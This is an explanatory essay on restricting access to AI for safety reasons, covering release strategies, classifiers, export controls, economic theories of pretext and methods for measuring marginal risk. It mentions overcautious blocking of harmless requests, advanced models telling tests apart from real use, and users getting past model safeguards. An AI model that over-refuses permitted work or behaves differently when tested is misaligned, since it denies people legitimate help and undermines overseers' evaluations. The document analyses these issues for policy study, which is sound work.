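# Safety as a Reason for Restricting Access to AI: Telling Risk Reduction from Pretext

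## What does it mean to restrict access to AI for safety?

An access restriction is any rule or technical limit on who may use an AI system, or for what. Companies that build the most capable systems have placed such limits on their own products since at least 2019, and the United States government imposed its own in June 2026. They usually cite safety or security, on the grounds that the system could help someone write malware, design a pathogen or flood the internet with fake news. The danger is often real, but safety is also a convenient justification for refusing a competitor or a foreign customer, and outsiders can have trouble telling whether a given refusal is really about safety.

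Most of the systems in dispute are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce text and computer code. A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called parameters or weights. Who holds this file matters a good deal, because anyone with the file and powerful enough computers can run the model, alter it and pass it on.

### Who keeps out whom

Most often, developers restrict their own users' access. In 2026, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, sold one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, anyone could use Fable 5.1, but only vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences could use Mythos 5.1, which had looser safeguards.

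A developer may also want to keep out its rivals. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists malware and much of virology among the requests that Fable 5 will not answer. It also lists distillation, which means training one AI model on another's outputs, and a narrow set of engineering tasks involved in building advanced models. Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, as the company noted in a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog.

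States exclude people too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off two new models from all foreign nationals. Two weeks later OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to customers the Trump administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). In that case the state was restricting the company, which could no longer freely choose its own customers. OpenAI complied but said publicly that it did not want the arrangement to become the "long-term default".

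Who is excluded matters because it affects what the excluder stands to gain. A developer that turns away an ordinary user gives up a sale, but if it turns away a rival, it may be protecting later sales. A government that shuts out foreigners may be trying to protect an industry or a military lead.

### How the restrictions work

Developers can choose levels of access between full release and secrecy. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted websites, programming interfaces, downloadable and fully open. More open access makes it easier for outsiders to study and audit a system, but harder for the developer to control misuse.

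In a staged release, the developer releases a system in steps, often starting with a weaker version or a small group of users, and studies the effects of each step before taking the next. A leak can end this process early. In 2022, the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its maker opened a hosted version. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board choose the early users, so that auditors need not fear losing access over unflattering findings.

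When a company offers access to a model through its own servers, the developer keeps control of the weights. Users type into a web page or connect their own software through an API (application programming interface), and they receive only the model's answers. Shevlane (2022) explained in *Structured Access* that this lets the developer set rules, watch for violations, cap the number of queries and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. None of these controls is practical once thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

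Trusted access schemes give vetted users capabilities that the public does not get. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. For example, when a user requests a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for a flaw already made public, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses. The version for verified defenders writes the exploit but will not run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to a smaller set of partners, will do both. Applicants may have to describe their organisation and the defensive work they plan, and OpenAI reviews each request before granting access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argues for building such schemes around defenders, since a blanket refusal can deprive them of tools that attackers may steal, build or find elsewhere.

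A classifier is a separate AI system that detects certain requests and blocks or reroutes them. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Fable 5, and when one flags a request, a weaker Claude model usually answers instead. The classifiers also check the files and search results that the model reads, so a user can trigger one without typing anything suspicious. A harmless request that a classifier stops is called a false positive.

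Identity checks tie an account to a person, which makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new name. Claude users who get a verification prompt must show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Organisations also supply a legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic says it does this to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and comply with the law.

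An export control is a government rule limiting the supply of goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. The rule binds the supplier, who must work out which customers count as foreign. It can apply even when nothing crosses a border. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, the June directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

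Licensing reverses the usual default by requiring an authority's permission before anyone may release or use a certain kind of system. The authority can attach conditions or revoke the permission. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes something close to this, with regulators rather than developers sorting users into tiers by purpose. The US framework of June 2026 allows for up to 30 days of government vetting before a model's public release, but it is milder on paper because developers take part voluntarily.

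### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

The best-known early case is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It could continue a user's opening lines for several coherent paragraphs, though it sometimes needed a few tries and sometimes made errors, such as describing fires burning under water.

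OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would withhold the full GPT-2 model's weights, training data and training code. OpenAI released a technical paper and a much smaller version with 124 million parameters instead. It worried that people would use the full model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was unsure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many organisations could publish such a model at first and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

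OpenAI's February announcement did not promise that the full model would ever be released. OpenAI changed its position in May, as MIT Technology Review reported, and began to speak of a "staged release". That month it published a version with 355 million parameters and shared the two larger versions with outside partners. It released a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Before the full model came out, a group of students published a similar one, partly to show that it could be done.

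When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) give a fuller account in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. They had watched online forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns, and found people talking about misusing GPT-2 and a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone had the skill to carry out much. They attributed the talk to the press coverage that followed the announcement, and concluded that unskilled actors were a less immediate threat than they had thought. They could not draw the same conclusion about state-backed groups, whose work is hard to observe.

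The findings were mixed. A partner institute that studies terrorism showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time, but the company had estimated in August that a usable detector would need to reach at least 99.9 per cent. One argument for release was that readers in a Cornell University survey found the full model's articles barely more credible than those from the version already in circulation, scoring them 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10 respectively.

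The lack of visible misuse does not prove much. OpenAI was judging its own decision, its monitors could see only public discussion, and for most of the nine months few outsiders had the model that worried the company. One would expect to see little misuse whether the delay had worked or the danger had been small all along.

The digital-rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2, but objected that the company was hinting at dangers without backing them up. Some people accused OpenAI of drumming up hype. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) addressed that charge, and its writer, a former OpenAI intern, admitted to being shocked at how well the model wrote. In the online magazine The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* called for release, while *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the delay on the ground that faking media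 had never been so easy.

### Pretext, and what resembles it

The complaint about hype was, in effect, an accusation of pretext. A pretext is a stated reason that is not the real reason for a decision. A pretext can be factually true. A company can cite a real danger but act only to help its sales, in which case it would have made the same decision if the danger did not exist.

Honest error differs from pretext because the people deciding believe the reason they give but have the facts wrong. OpenAI's early view of unskilled misusers may be an example. A forecast that turns out too pessimistic shows bad faith only if the forecaster knew better when making it.

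Excessive caution responds to a real and sincerely feared hazard but blocks more than the hazard warrants. Anthropic came close to describing its own conduct this way in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company said it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate people with harmless ones. A more precise filter would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. An update in August then cut the number of rerouted biology requests by about 85 per cent. It is debatable whether the original block was too broad, given that the fear was of biological weapons. But Anthropic was open about how broad it was and narrowed it when it had a better classifier, which is evidence against pretext.

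A decision has mixed motives when it is made partly for the stated reason and partly for another. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its own servers, which Shevlane attributes partly to commercial considerations and partly to a fear that people would use an open model to mass-produce disinformation. The arrangement let OpenAI both refuse access to spammers and charge other users. In some cases either motive would have been enough by itself, while in others the decision needed both.

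A large company probably has mixed motives as a rule, since it has no single mind. According to RUSI's analysis, people at the AI laboratories who believe in the catastrophic risks have long worked alongside people who see talk of danger as a way to raise investors' expectations.

### Motive and merit

Whether a restriction reduces risk is a separate question from why someone imposed it, so judging its merit does not establish the motive, or vice versa.

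Shevlane uses laboratories that print DNA to order as a comparison. They need to screen orders so that nobody can buy the makings of a biological weapon. If the largest laboratory lobbies to make expensive screening compulsory because its small competitors cannot afford it, its motive is bad, but the dangerous sequences are no less dangerous, and the screening may still stop someone from buying one. Suppose instead that the laboratory screens orders because it sincerely fears misuse, but a customer it refuses can buy a printing machine with no lock on it and print the sequence at home. The laboratory's sincerity does not prevent this substitution, in which a blocked user switches to another tool that does the same job.

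Microsoft's release of DialoGPT, a chatbot, is a real example of a sincere safety restriction in AI. The researchers who built it worried that it often produced offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Substitute code was available online, so, as Shevlane points out, users who looked for it could get the full chatbot, while everyone else couldn't use it even for harmless purposes.

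Judging a restriction's merit takes different evidence from judging the motive behind it. Merit depends on what the system can do, what alternatives blocked users have and whom the restriction stops in practice. Evidence of motive includes internal messages, the timing of the decision and any exceptions the company makes for favored users. A leaked email about market share could suggest that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for commercial reasons, but it would not show whether spammers could have used the model. Even if everyone at the company had been sincere, other groups could still have replicated it.

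A restriction's motive and its effectiveness should be judged separately because the distinction affects what to do next. A sincere restriction that stops nobody should be lifted. A useful one adopted for selfish reasons may be worth keeping under someone else's control. Shevlane allows for governments or independent bodies to set the terms of access, which developers now mostly set for themselves.

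## Who gains when safety is the reason for keeping others out?

A restriction can protect the public and also make money for somebody, and anyone who profits has a reason to argue for it whether or not they care about the danger. Economists have described three ways this happens: bootleggers and Baptists, regulatory capture, and raising rivals' costs. Scholars of international relations describe a fourth, securitisation, which mostly concerns governments. All four theories are decades older than the current disputes over AI.

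### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle began reviewing proposed federal regulations in 1976, expecting to teach the regulators some economics, but found that many of them already knew it. He also found that businesses did not always oppose costly rules, and that some feared he might get the rules removed.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle used the American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays to show how moral campaigners and people who profit can support the same restriction. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the laws too, because they gained customers when their legal competitors had to close for the day. Regulators also liked the laws because they were easy to administer.

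In AI, the Baptists might be biologists who fear that a model will help someone make a pathogen, and the bootlegger might be a developer whose competitors cannot afford the required safeguards. People with both motives can work at the same company. Yandle also thought regulators preferred simple, uniform rules because these leave fewer decisions to get wrong and are easier to enforce. Officials may therefore choose a blunt restriction even if no company has lobbied for it.

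Yandle later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out that the 1983 article leaves out voters. A politician may restrict something simply because voters are angry about it, without any bootlegger's help. The theory is also vague about which moral arguments will succeed. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review by an economist who had served in several administrations, found that which ones succeed varies dramatically with who is in office.

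### Regulatory capture

University of Chicago economist George Stigler made a stronger claim than Yandle in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit.

George Stigler's account of regulation starts from the state's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry could ask the state for cash, but new firms would then enter to claim a share, so it does better to ask for a rule that keeps them out. In return, it gives a political party votes and resources, such as campaign contributions. The public loses more than the industry gains, but each voter loses so little that learning about the rule isn't worth the trouble.

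One of Stigler's examples was the United States' quotas on oil imports, which were supposedly meant to secure a domestic supply in wartime. The quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Stigler argued that if defence had been the real aim, a tariff would have been cheaper, because the Treasury would have kept the profits from excluding foreign oil.

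He also studied the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. A truck does no more damage to a road by stopping at a second station, so the lower limit is hard to explain as road protection. Across the country, though, states with better roads allowed heavier trucks, as one would expect if legislators also cared about the roads. The railways' interests and the public's both seem to have influenced the limits.

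Stigler's evidence on occupational licensing was weaker. He expected large, urban occupations to win licensing laws earlier, but more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he admitted that the results were not robust. An essay in the online magazine ProMarket lists overclaiming first among his article's five core weaknesses. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article does not contain the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers now associate it with the idea.

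The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version of Stigler's theory, described in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Peltzman accepts that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. Established drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators. Congress's 2010 banking reforms led many smaller banks to close or sell. Peltzman's version suits AI better than Stigler's because it applies even if nobody bought the rule.

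The US executive order on AI of June 2026 gives large developers the kind of opportunity Stigler described. Under the order, the Treasury and other agencies work with AI developers to design the framework for reviewing new models, and the order mentions no other group. Developers also help the government choose the "trusted partners" who get early access, a term the order leaves undefined. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that leading firms could use this to entrench themselves, and notes that one law firm was soon urging companies to position themselves for selection. This doesn't show that any developer has used the order to exclude a competitor. RUSI is more worried about government pressure on companies. Without shared standards, it argues, each company has to negotiate with the government alone, and the government can shape what the company sells.

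### Raising rivals' costs

A company can profit from a rule without controlling the regulator. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes a market with one dominant firm and many small competitors. The dominant firm raises the others' costs, for example by supporting a compulsory product standard. The small firms then supply less at any given price. Some of their customers turn to the dominant firm, which can charge more, sell more, or both.

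In the model, the dominant firm's profit is *px* − *C*(*x*, *a*), where *p* is the price, *x* is the firm's output, *C* is its total cost and *a* is how hard it pursues the strategy. It can sell *x* = *D*(*p*) − *S*(*p*, *a*), which is total demand minus its competitors' supply. A higher *a* reduces *S* but may increase *C*. The strategy is profitable if, at the firm's old level of output, it raises the price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost.

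Suppose a testing rule raises costs by $3 per unit for small firms and $1 per unit for the dominant firm. If the market price rises by $2, the dominant firm earns an extra dollar on each unit, while the small firms earn a dollar less. The dominant firm would therefore support the rule even though it raises its own costs.

Raising rivals' costs is less risky for a dominant firm than selling below cost to drive them out. A firm that sells below cost loses money first and may never recover it, whereas raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if no rival leaves the market. Customers usually lose because prices rise. But Salop and Scheffman allowed for a strategy that also increases demand, in which case customers may be better off despite paying more. A safety standard could increase demand by making people trust the product.

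Scheffman later became one of the theory's more useful critics. In *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, Scheffman and Higgins acknowledge that raising rivals' costs may raise or lower prices, and may even increase those rivals' profits. They think a more serious limitation is that the theory cannot distinguish this strategy from ordinary competition, which also hurts competitors. For example, a developer that releases a much better model forces others to spend more on research, but that is no reason to forbid the release.

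Scheffman had learned this while working on a case against the largest American oil companies, which the government suspected of squeezing independent fuel sellers. The companies' documents were full of concern about the independents, with hints of plans to shut them out. This was evidence of a motive, but the sales figures did not show that the independents had been harmed. The independents were gaining market share, largely because the big companies were selling them more fuel.

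### A $10 million rule

If a rule required every AI developer to spend $10 million a year on safety tests, a company with $5 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2 per cent of it on the tests, while a company with $50 million would spend 20 per cent. If both made a 15 per cent profit before the rule, the large company's profit would fall from $750 million to $740 million, and the small company would go from a $7.5 million profit to a $2.5 million loss.

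Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the early theory dealt mainly with costs that rise with each unit sold. A flat $10 million cost does not make serving one more customer more expensive, so it helps the large company only if it drives small competitors out or discourages new ones from starting.

Lawmakers could exempt companies with revenue below $100 million:

| Annual revenue | Cost without exemption | Cost with exemption |
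|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% of revenue | nothing |
| $101 million | 9.9% of revenue | 9.9% of revenue |
| $5 billion | 0.2% of revenue | 0.2% of revenue |

The exemption gives the smallest company a slight advantage over the largest, but it moves the problem to companies near the threshold. At the same 15 per cent margin, a company with revenue of $99 million makes a profit of about $15 million. Once it crosses the threshold and has to pay the compliance cost, it needs about $166 million in revenue to make the same profit. A dominant firm might support this exemption because it hinders the mid-sized companies most likely to become serious competitors. Phasing in the cost would reduce the problem.

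Small firms can also lobby for exemptions. Stigler found that they often get more from regulation than their size would suggest. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed each day, compared with 3.8 per cent for the largest.

However, revenue is a poor measure of danger. A company with few customers can build a hazardous model, and an exemption based on revenue would let it skip the tests. Revenue is also a poor measure of who can afford the tests, since an AI start-up that sells very little may have raised billions from investors. Anyone who proposed to license AI developers and charge them all the same fee would face the same difficulties.

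### Securitisation

Governments may gain power by restricting access, though they don't usually do it to increase sales. The political scientist Ole Wæver argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that when officials call something a security problem, they claim a special right to do whatever is necessary to stop it. He thought it hard to prevent those in power from using this claim for their own purposes.

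Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998), in *Security*, developed the idea into the Copenhagen School's theory of securitisation. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out the steps. A speaker with authority, such as a minister, declares that something valuable, often the state, faces a threat to its survival. An audience, such as the public or other members of the elite, accepts the claim. The speaker can then take measures that would have been unacceptable in ordinary politics. If the audience rejects the claim, the speaker has only attempted securitisation.

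Since 2001 governments have used the threat of terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights, although traffic accidents kill many more people each year. RUSI sees something similar in the June 2026 order and the directive that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's new models. It accepts that advanced AI deserves some attention from security agencies, but objects that a few people are deciding who may use the models, on terms that nobody else can see.

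Securitization theory is unclear about the audience a speaker must persuade. Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, points out that researchers often cannot tell which audience matters or when the speaker has persuaded it. The June directive was a letter from the Commerce Secretary to one company, and it isn't obvious whether he had to convince the company, Congress, voters or anyone at all.

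Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, would drop both the audience and the requirement that the threat be existential from the definition of securitisation. Democracies often respond to threats under ordinary law, and Floyd thinks these responses should count as securitisation too. On her definition, securitisation succeeds when someone identifies a threat, the relevant people act, and the speaker justifies the action by referring to the threat. The June directive easily meets this definition.

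A more important limitation is that the theory examines what a claim about a threat accomplishes, not whether it is true. Elsewhere, Floyd argues that most people who make such claims believe them, and that the Copenhagen School has no way to show when they are wrong. Other critics think some problems, such as climate change, deserve emergency treatment. Saying that a government has securitised AI therefore doesn't imply that it has exaggerated the danger.

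### Why safety claims are hard to check

It is hard for outsiders to check whether the danger is real because the developer has most of the evidence, including the model, the full test results and the records of attempted misuse. Outsiders see what the developer chooses to publish, and they usually need its permission to run deeper tests.

Even those who get permission may not learn much. According to RUSI, some security researchers do not know what kind of access a developer has given them. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for independent evaluators to have "appropriate access" but does not define the term. Developers are also reluctant to let the EU's AI Office examine their models, because it is the regulator.

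Governments also keep some information secret. Under the June order, the National Security Agency uses a classified process to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to need review, so an outsider who thinks the threshold is too low cannot check it. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, evaluates models under powers set out in public law.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A detailed report on how a model helped with a cyberattack could help the next attacker, and records of misuse contain customers' private conversations. But a dishonest developer can give the same reasons. The same secrecy would also help a developer that wanted to play down a danger to keep selling its product.

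Outsiders can measure the drawbacks of a restriction more easily than its benefits. A biologist can count the harmless questions a model refuses to answer, but not the attacks that the refusals prevented. This can make a useful restriction look worse than it is, although secrecy can have the opposite effect when a restriction is useless.

### What the winners can and cannot tell us

A hazard can be real even when someone profits from the rule against it, as in Shevlane's example of the DNA laboratory. So even with so little evidence available, a restriction shouldn't be judged only by who profits from it.

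Some restrictions also reduce sales for the company that imposes them. Anthropic's broad biology block on Fable 5, for example, frustrated its customers. A government's restrictions can hurt its country's companies too. RUSI warns that limits on American models may push other countries towards Chinese ones that anyone can download. Such losses make a purely commercial motive less likely, but they don't rule it out. A company may give up some sales to gain a reputation for caution, or to stay close to a government whose contracts are worth more. Showing that safety is a pretext requires evidence about the decision itself, such as exceptions that make no sense on safety grounds.

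Critics who favour open access have commercial interests as well. Stigler remarked that butter producers want less margarine and more bread. A company that sells computer chips or rents out servers likewise benefits when powerful models are free, because people need hardware to run them. Huawei, which makes chips, markets the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. A start-up that builds its product on someone else's model saves money if that model is free to download. Any of these companies may be right that a particular restriction is too broad, but their claims need the same checking as those of a developer that wants to keep its model closed.

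## How can one tell whether a restriction reduces risk?

A restriction reduces risk if less harm happens with it than would have happened without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so a defender of the restriction has to name a specific harm, because "misuse" is too vague to measure, and explain how access leads to it, including which step the AI system makes easier. The defender also has to estimate the marginal risk, which is the harm the system adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. Finally, the defender has to show that the restriction still has an effect after some of the people it blocks have switched to something else.

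Phishing shows why it matters which steps toward a harm are difficult. A language model can write a fraudulent email, but criminals could already do that, and spam filters stop many such emails regardless of who or what wrote them. If writing the email was never the difficult step, refusing to write it prevents very little fraud.

### The six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns this reasoning into a procedure adapted from threat analysis in computer security. The procedure is designed for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but most of it applies to any decision about access.

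The analyst first identifies the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model. The analyst then estimates how much of the harm already happens without the model, and next lists the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal laws.

The analyst looks for evidence of marginal risk only in the fourth step. A model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds none. The analyst can also compare the model with a more restricted release of it, but then has to check how well those restrictions work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model is safer, since users can sometimes get around its safeguards.

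The fifth step is to assess how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk, perhaps with the help of the same models. The sixth is to state the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how quickly the models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the procedure on two threats. The first was the use of open-weight models to find software flaws automatically. Attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the models too, and the researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with an open-weight model, so they judged the marginal risk low.

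The second threat was fake sexual images of real people. People could already make these with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to make more than 100,000. But people could adapt open-weight image models to depict a particular person, and non-experts could then run them on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk in this case, but didn't think anyone could stop the general models from spreading, because they were already on people's devices. They recommended targeting the adapted versions and the sites that distributed the images. Even when the marginal risk is large, then, an access restriction is justified only if it can work.

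They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. None of the six could show by itself that open-weight models had increased the risk, though the studies weren't necessarily wrong. Researchers had disagreed partly because they were examining different steps.

### Later refinements and objections

The low rating for software flaws is now out of date. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model used security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users, and built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each. The sixth step had at least identified the assumption that might fail, since Kapoor and colleagues had stated that their rating assumed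 no dramatic change in the balance between attackers and defenders as models improved.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts the comparison with existing tools but argues that it should be made more than once. After a release, users can train a model further and weaken its safeguards. Testing before release has also become harder, because advanced models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. The paper therefore proposes triggers that would require a new evaluation.

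The baseline also changes as new models are released. If developers compare each model only with the one before it, ten releases that each raise the risk by 10 per cent will together multiply it by about 2.6, though no single release looks important. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2022, would show this growth. But it would be wrong for judging a new restriction, because the restriction cannot take back tools that people already have.

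Other researchers have tried to quantify the steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert opinion, and then estimates how much the models add. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a method for modeling cyberattack risk that divides AI's contribution into four parts: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step and the size of the harm.

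In a model that multiplies the probabilities of success at each step, small improvements can have large effects. If an attack has ten steps and each succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. Raising each step to 90 per cent raises the total to about 35 per cent. But experts have to guess many of the inputs, and for some harms, such as humans losing control of an AI system, they have no historical baseline to start from.

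### What a classifier prevents

Suppose a classifier screens 1 million sessions, 20 of which are malicious. It stops 95 per cent of the malicious sessions and 2 per cent of the rest, which comes to 19 malicious sessions and about 20,000 harmless ones. Although the classifier is quite accurate, more than 99.9 per cent of the sessions it stops are harmless, because malicious sessions are so rare.

If 60 per cent of the 19 blocked attackers try another tool that works just as well, the classifier prevents 7.6 attempts, or one for roughly every 2,600 harmless sessions it blocks. At $5 of lost time per harmless block, the total cost is about $100,000. The classifier is worth having if each prevented attempt would have cost more than about $13,000 on average.

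That average includes attempts that would have failed anyway. If only one in 1,000 would have succeeded, a successful one would have to cause more than $13 million of damage. A pandemic would easily exceed that, but a spam campaign probably wouldn't.

The result is much more sensitive to some assumptions than to others:

| Change to the example | Attempts prevented | Harmless blocks per attempt prevented | Break-even cost per attempt |
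|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 2,600 | $13,200 |
| No attackers switch | 19 | 1,050 | $5,300 |
| 90% of attackers switch | 1.9 | 10,500 | $52,600 |
| Classifier catches 99% | 7.9 | 2,500 | $12,600 |
| Classifier wrongly flags 0.2% | 7.6 | 260 | $1,300 |
| Only 2 sessions are malicious | 0.76 | 26,300 | $132,000 |
| Each harmless block costs $50 | 7.6 | 2,600 | $132,000 |

Cutting false positives to a tenth reduces the break-even cost to a tenth, while catching nearly every attacker hardly changes it. A developer in this position would do better to make its filter more precise, as Anthropic later did with Fable 5's biology block, than to make it stricter. The number of malicious sessions matters just as much, but the developer can only estimate it, because a flagged session rarely proves what the user intended.

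Switching is also more complicated than in the example. If the other tool is only half as good, attackers who switch succeed half as often, so the classifier does as much good as preventing 13.3 attempts, and the break-even cost falls to about $7,500. Harmless users can switch too, so a block may harm them less than it seems. And some attackers may never try the model because they expect to be blocked, in which case the classifier deters them without recording anything.

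There is little direct evidence of how often blocked attackers switch to other tools. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions that researchers found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This shows that attackers do use tools no company can shut down, but it doesn't show whether a closed model had refused them first.

An attacker might also rebuild a tool that its developer has withheld. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of this created by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Some developers of specialised biology models publish only part of their methods, sometimes to limit misuse. AISI expects general-purpose agents to get better at working out the unpublished parts, which would weaken that protection.

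### A trial with 153 novices

The marginal risk of a biological weapon is hard to study because no one can ethically ask volunteers to make one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used safer tasks that require similar skills. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The developers' safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured what the models could contribute without that restriction.

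The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had five tasks, three of which were the core steps in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

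Four people with language models completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. The language-model group did better at growing cells (68.8 per cent compared with 55.3 per cent) and tended to get further through the other procedures even when they didn't finish. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

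Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect of the language models might therefore have been anything from lowering the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

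This evidence was weaker than the researchers had hoped. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without language models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. The result makes a very large benefit to novices unlikely, but it doesn't show that restricting these models would have been useless. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who would be better at spotting a model's mistakes.

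*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. Its 57 novices answered difficult biology questions or completed programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, so the safeguards evidently restricted little.

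The two studies are compatible. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers both, suggests that language models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. For example, someone who can answer a question about growing a virus may still contaminate the cells while trying to grow it.

Hong's participants also used models that are now old. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, including recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Bad advice, as well as clumsiness, therefore held the participants back, and a repeat of the trial with newer models might turn out differently. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) add in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*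 that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They think biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience.

### How long a restriction can work

In cybersecurity, the most obvious substitute for a restricted model is an open-weight one. A restriction can therefore keep a capability from determined attackers for, at most, roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up.

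Lee and Barry estimated this delay for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), using an index that combines scores from cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160. That is higher than GPT-5.4, a closed model from March (157), but lower than two closed models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165). By October the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

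Epoch AI counts its six to seven months back from October, but GLM-5.3 came out in August. An attacker who wanted a model of that quality therefore waited only about five months after GPT-5.4's release.

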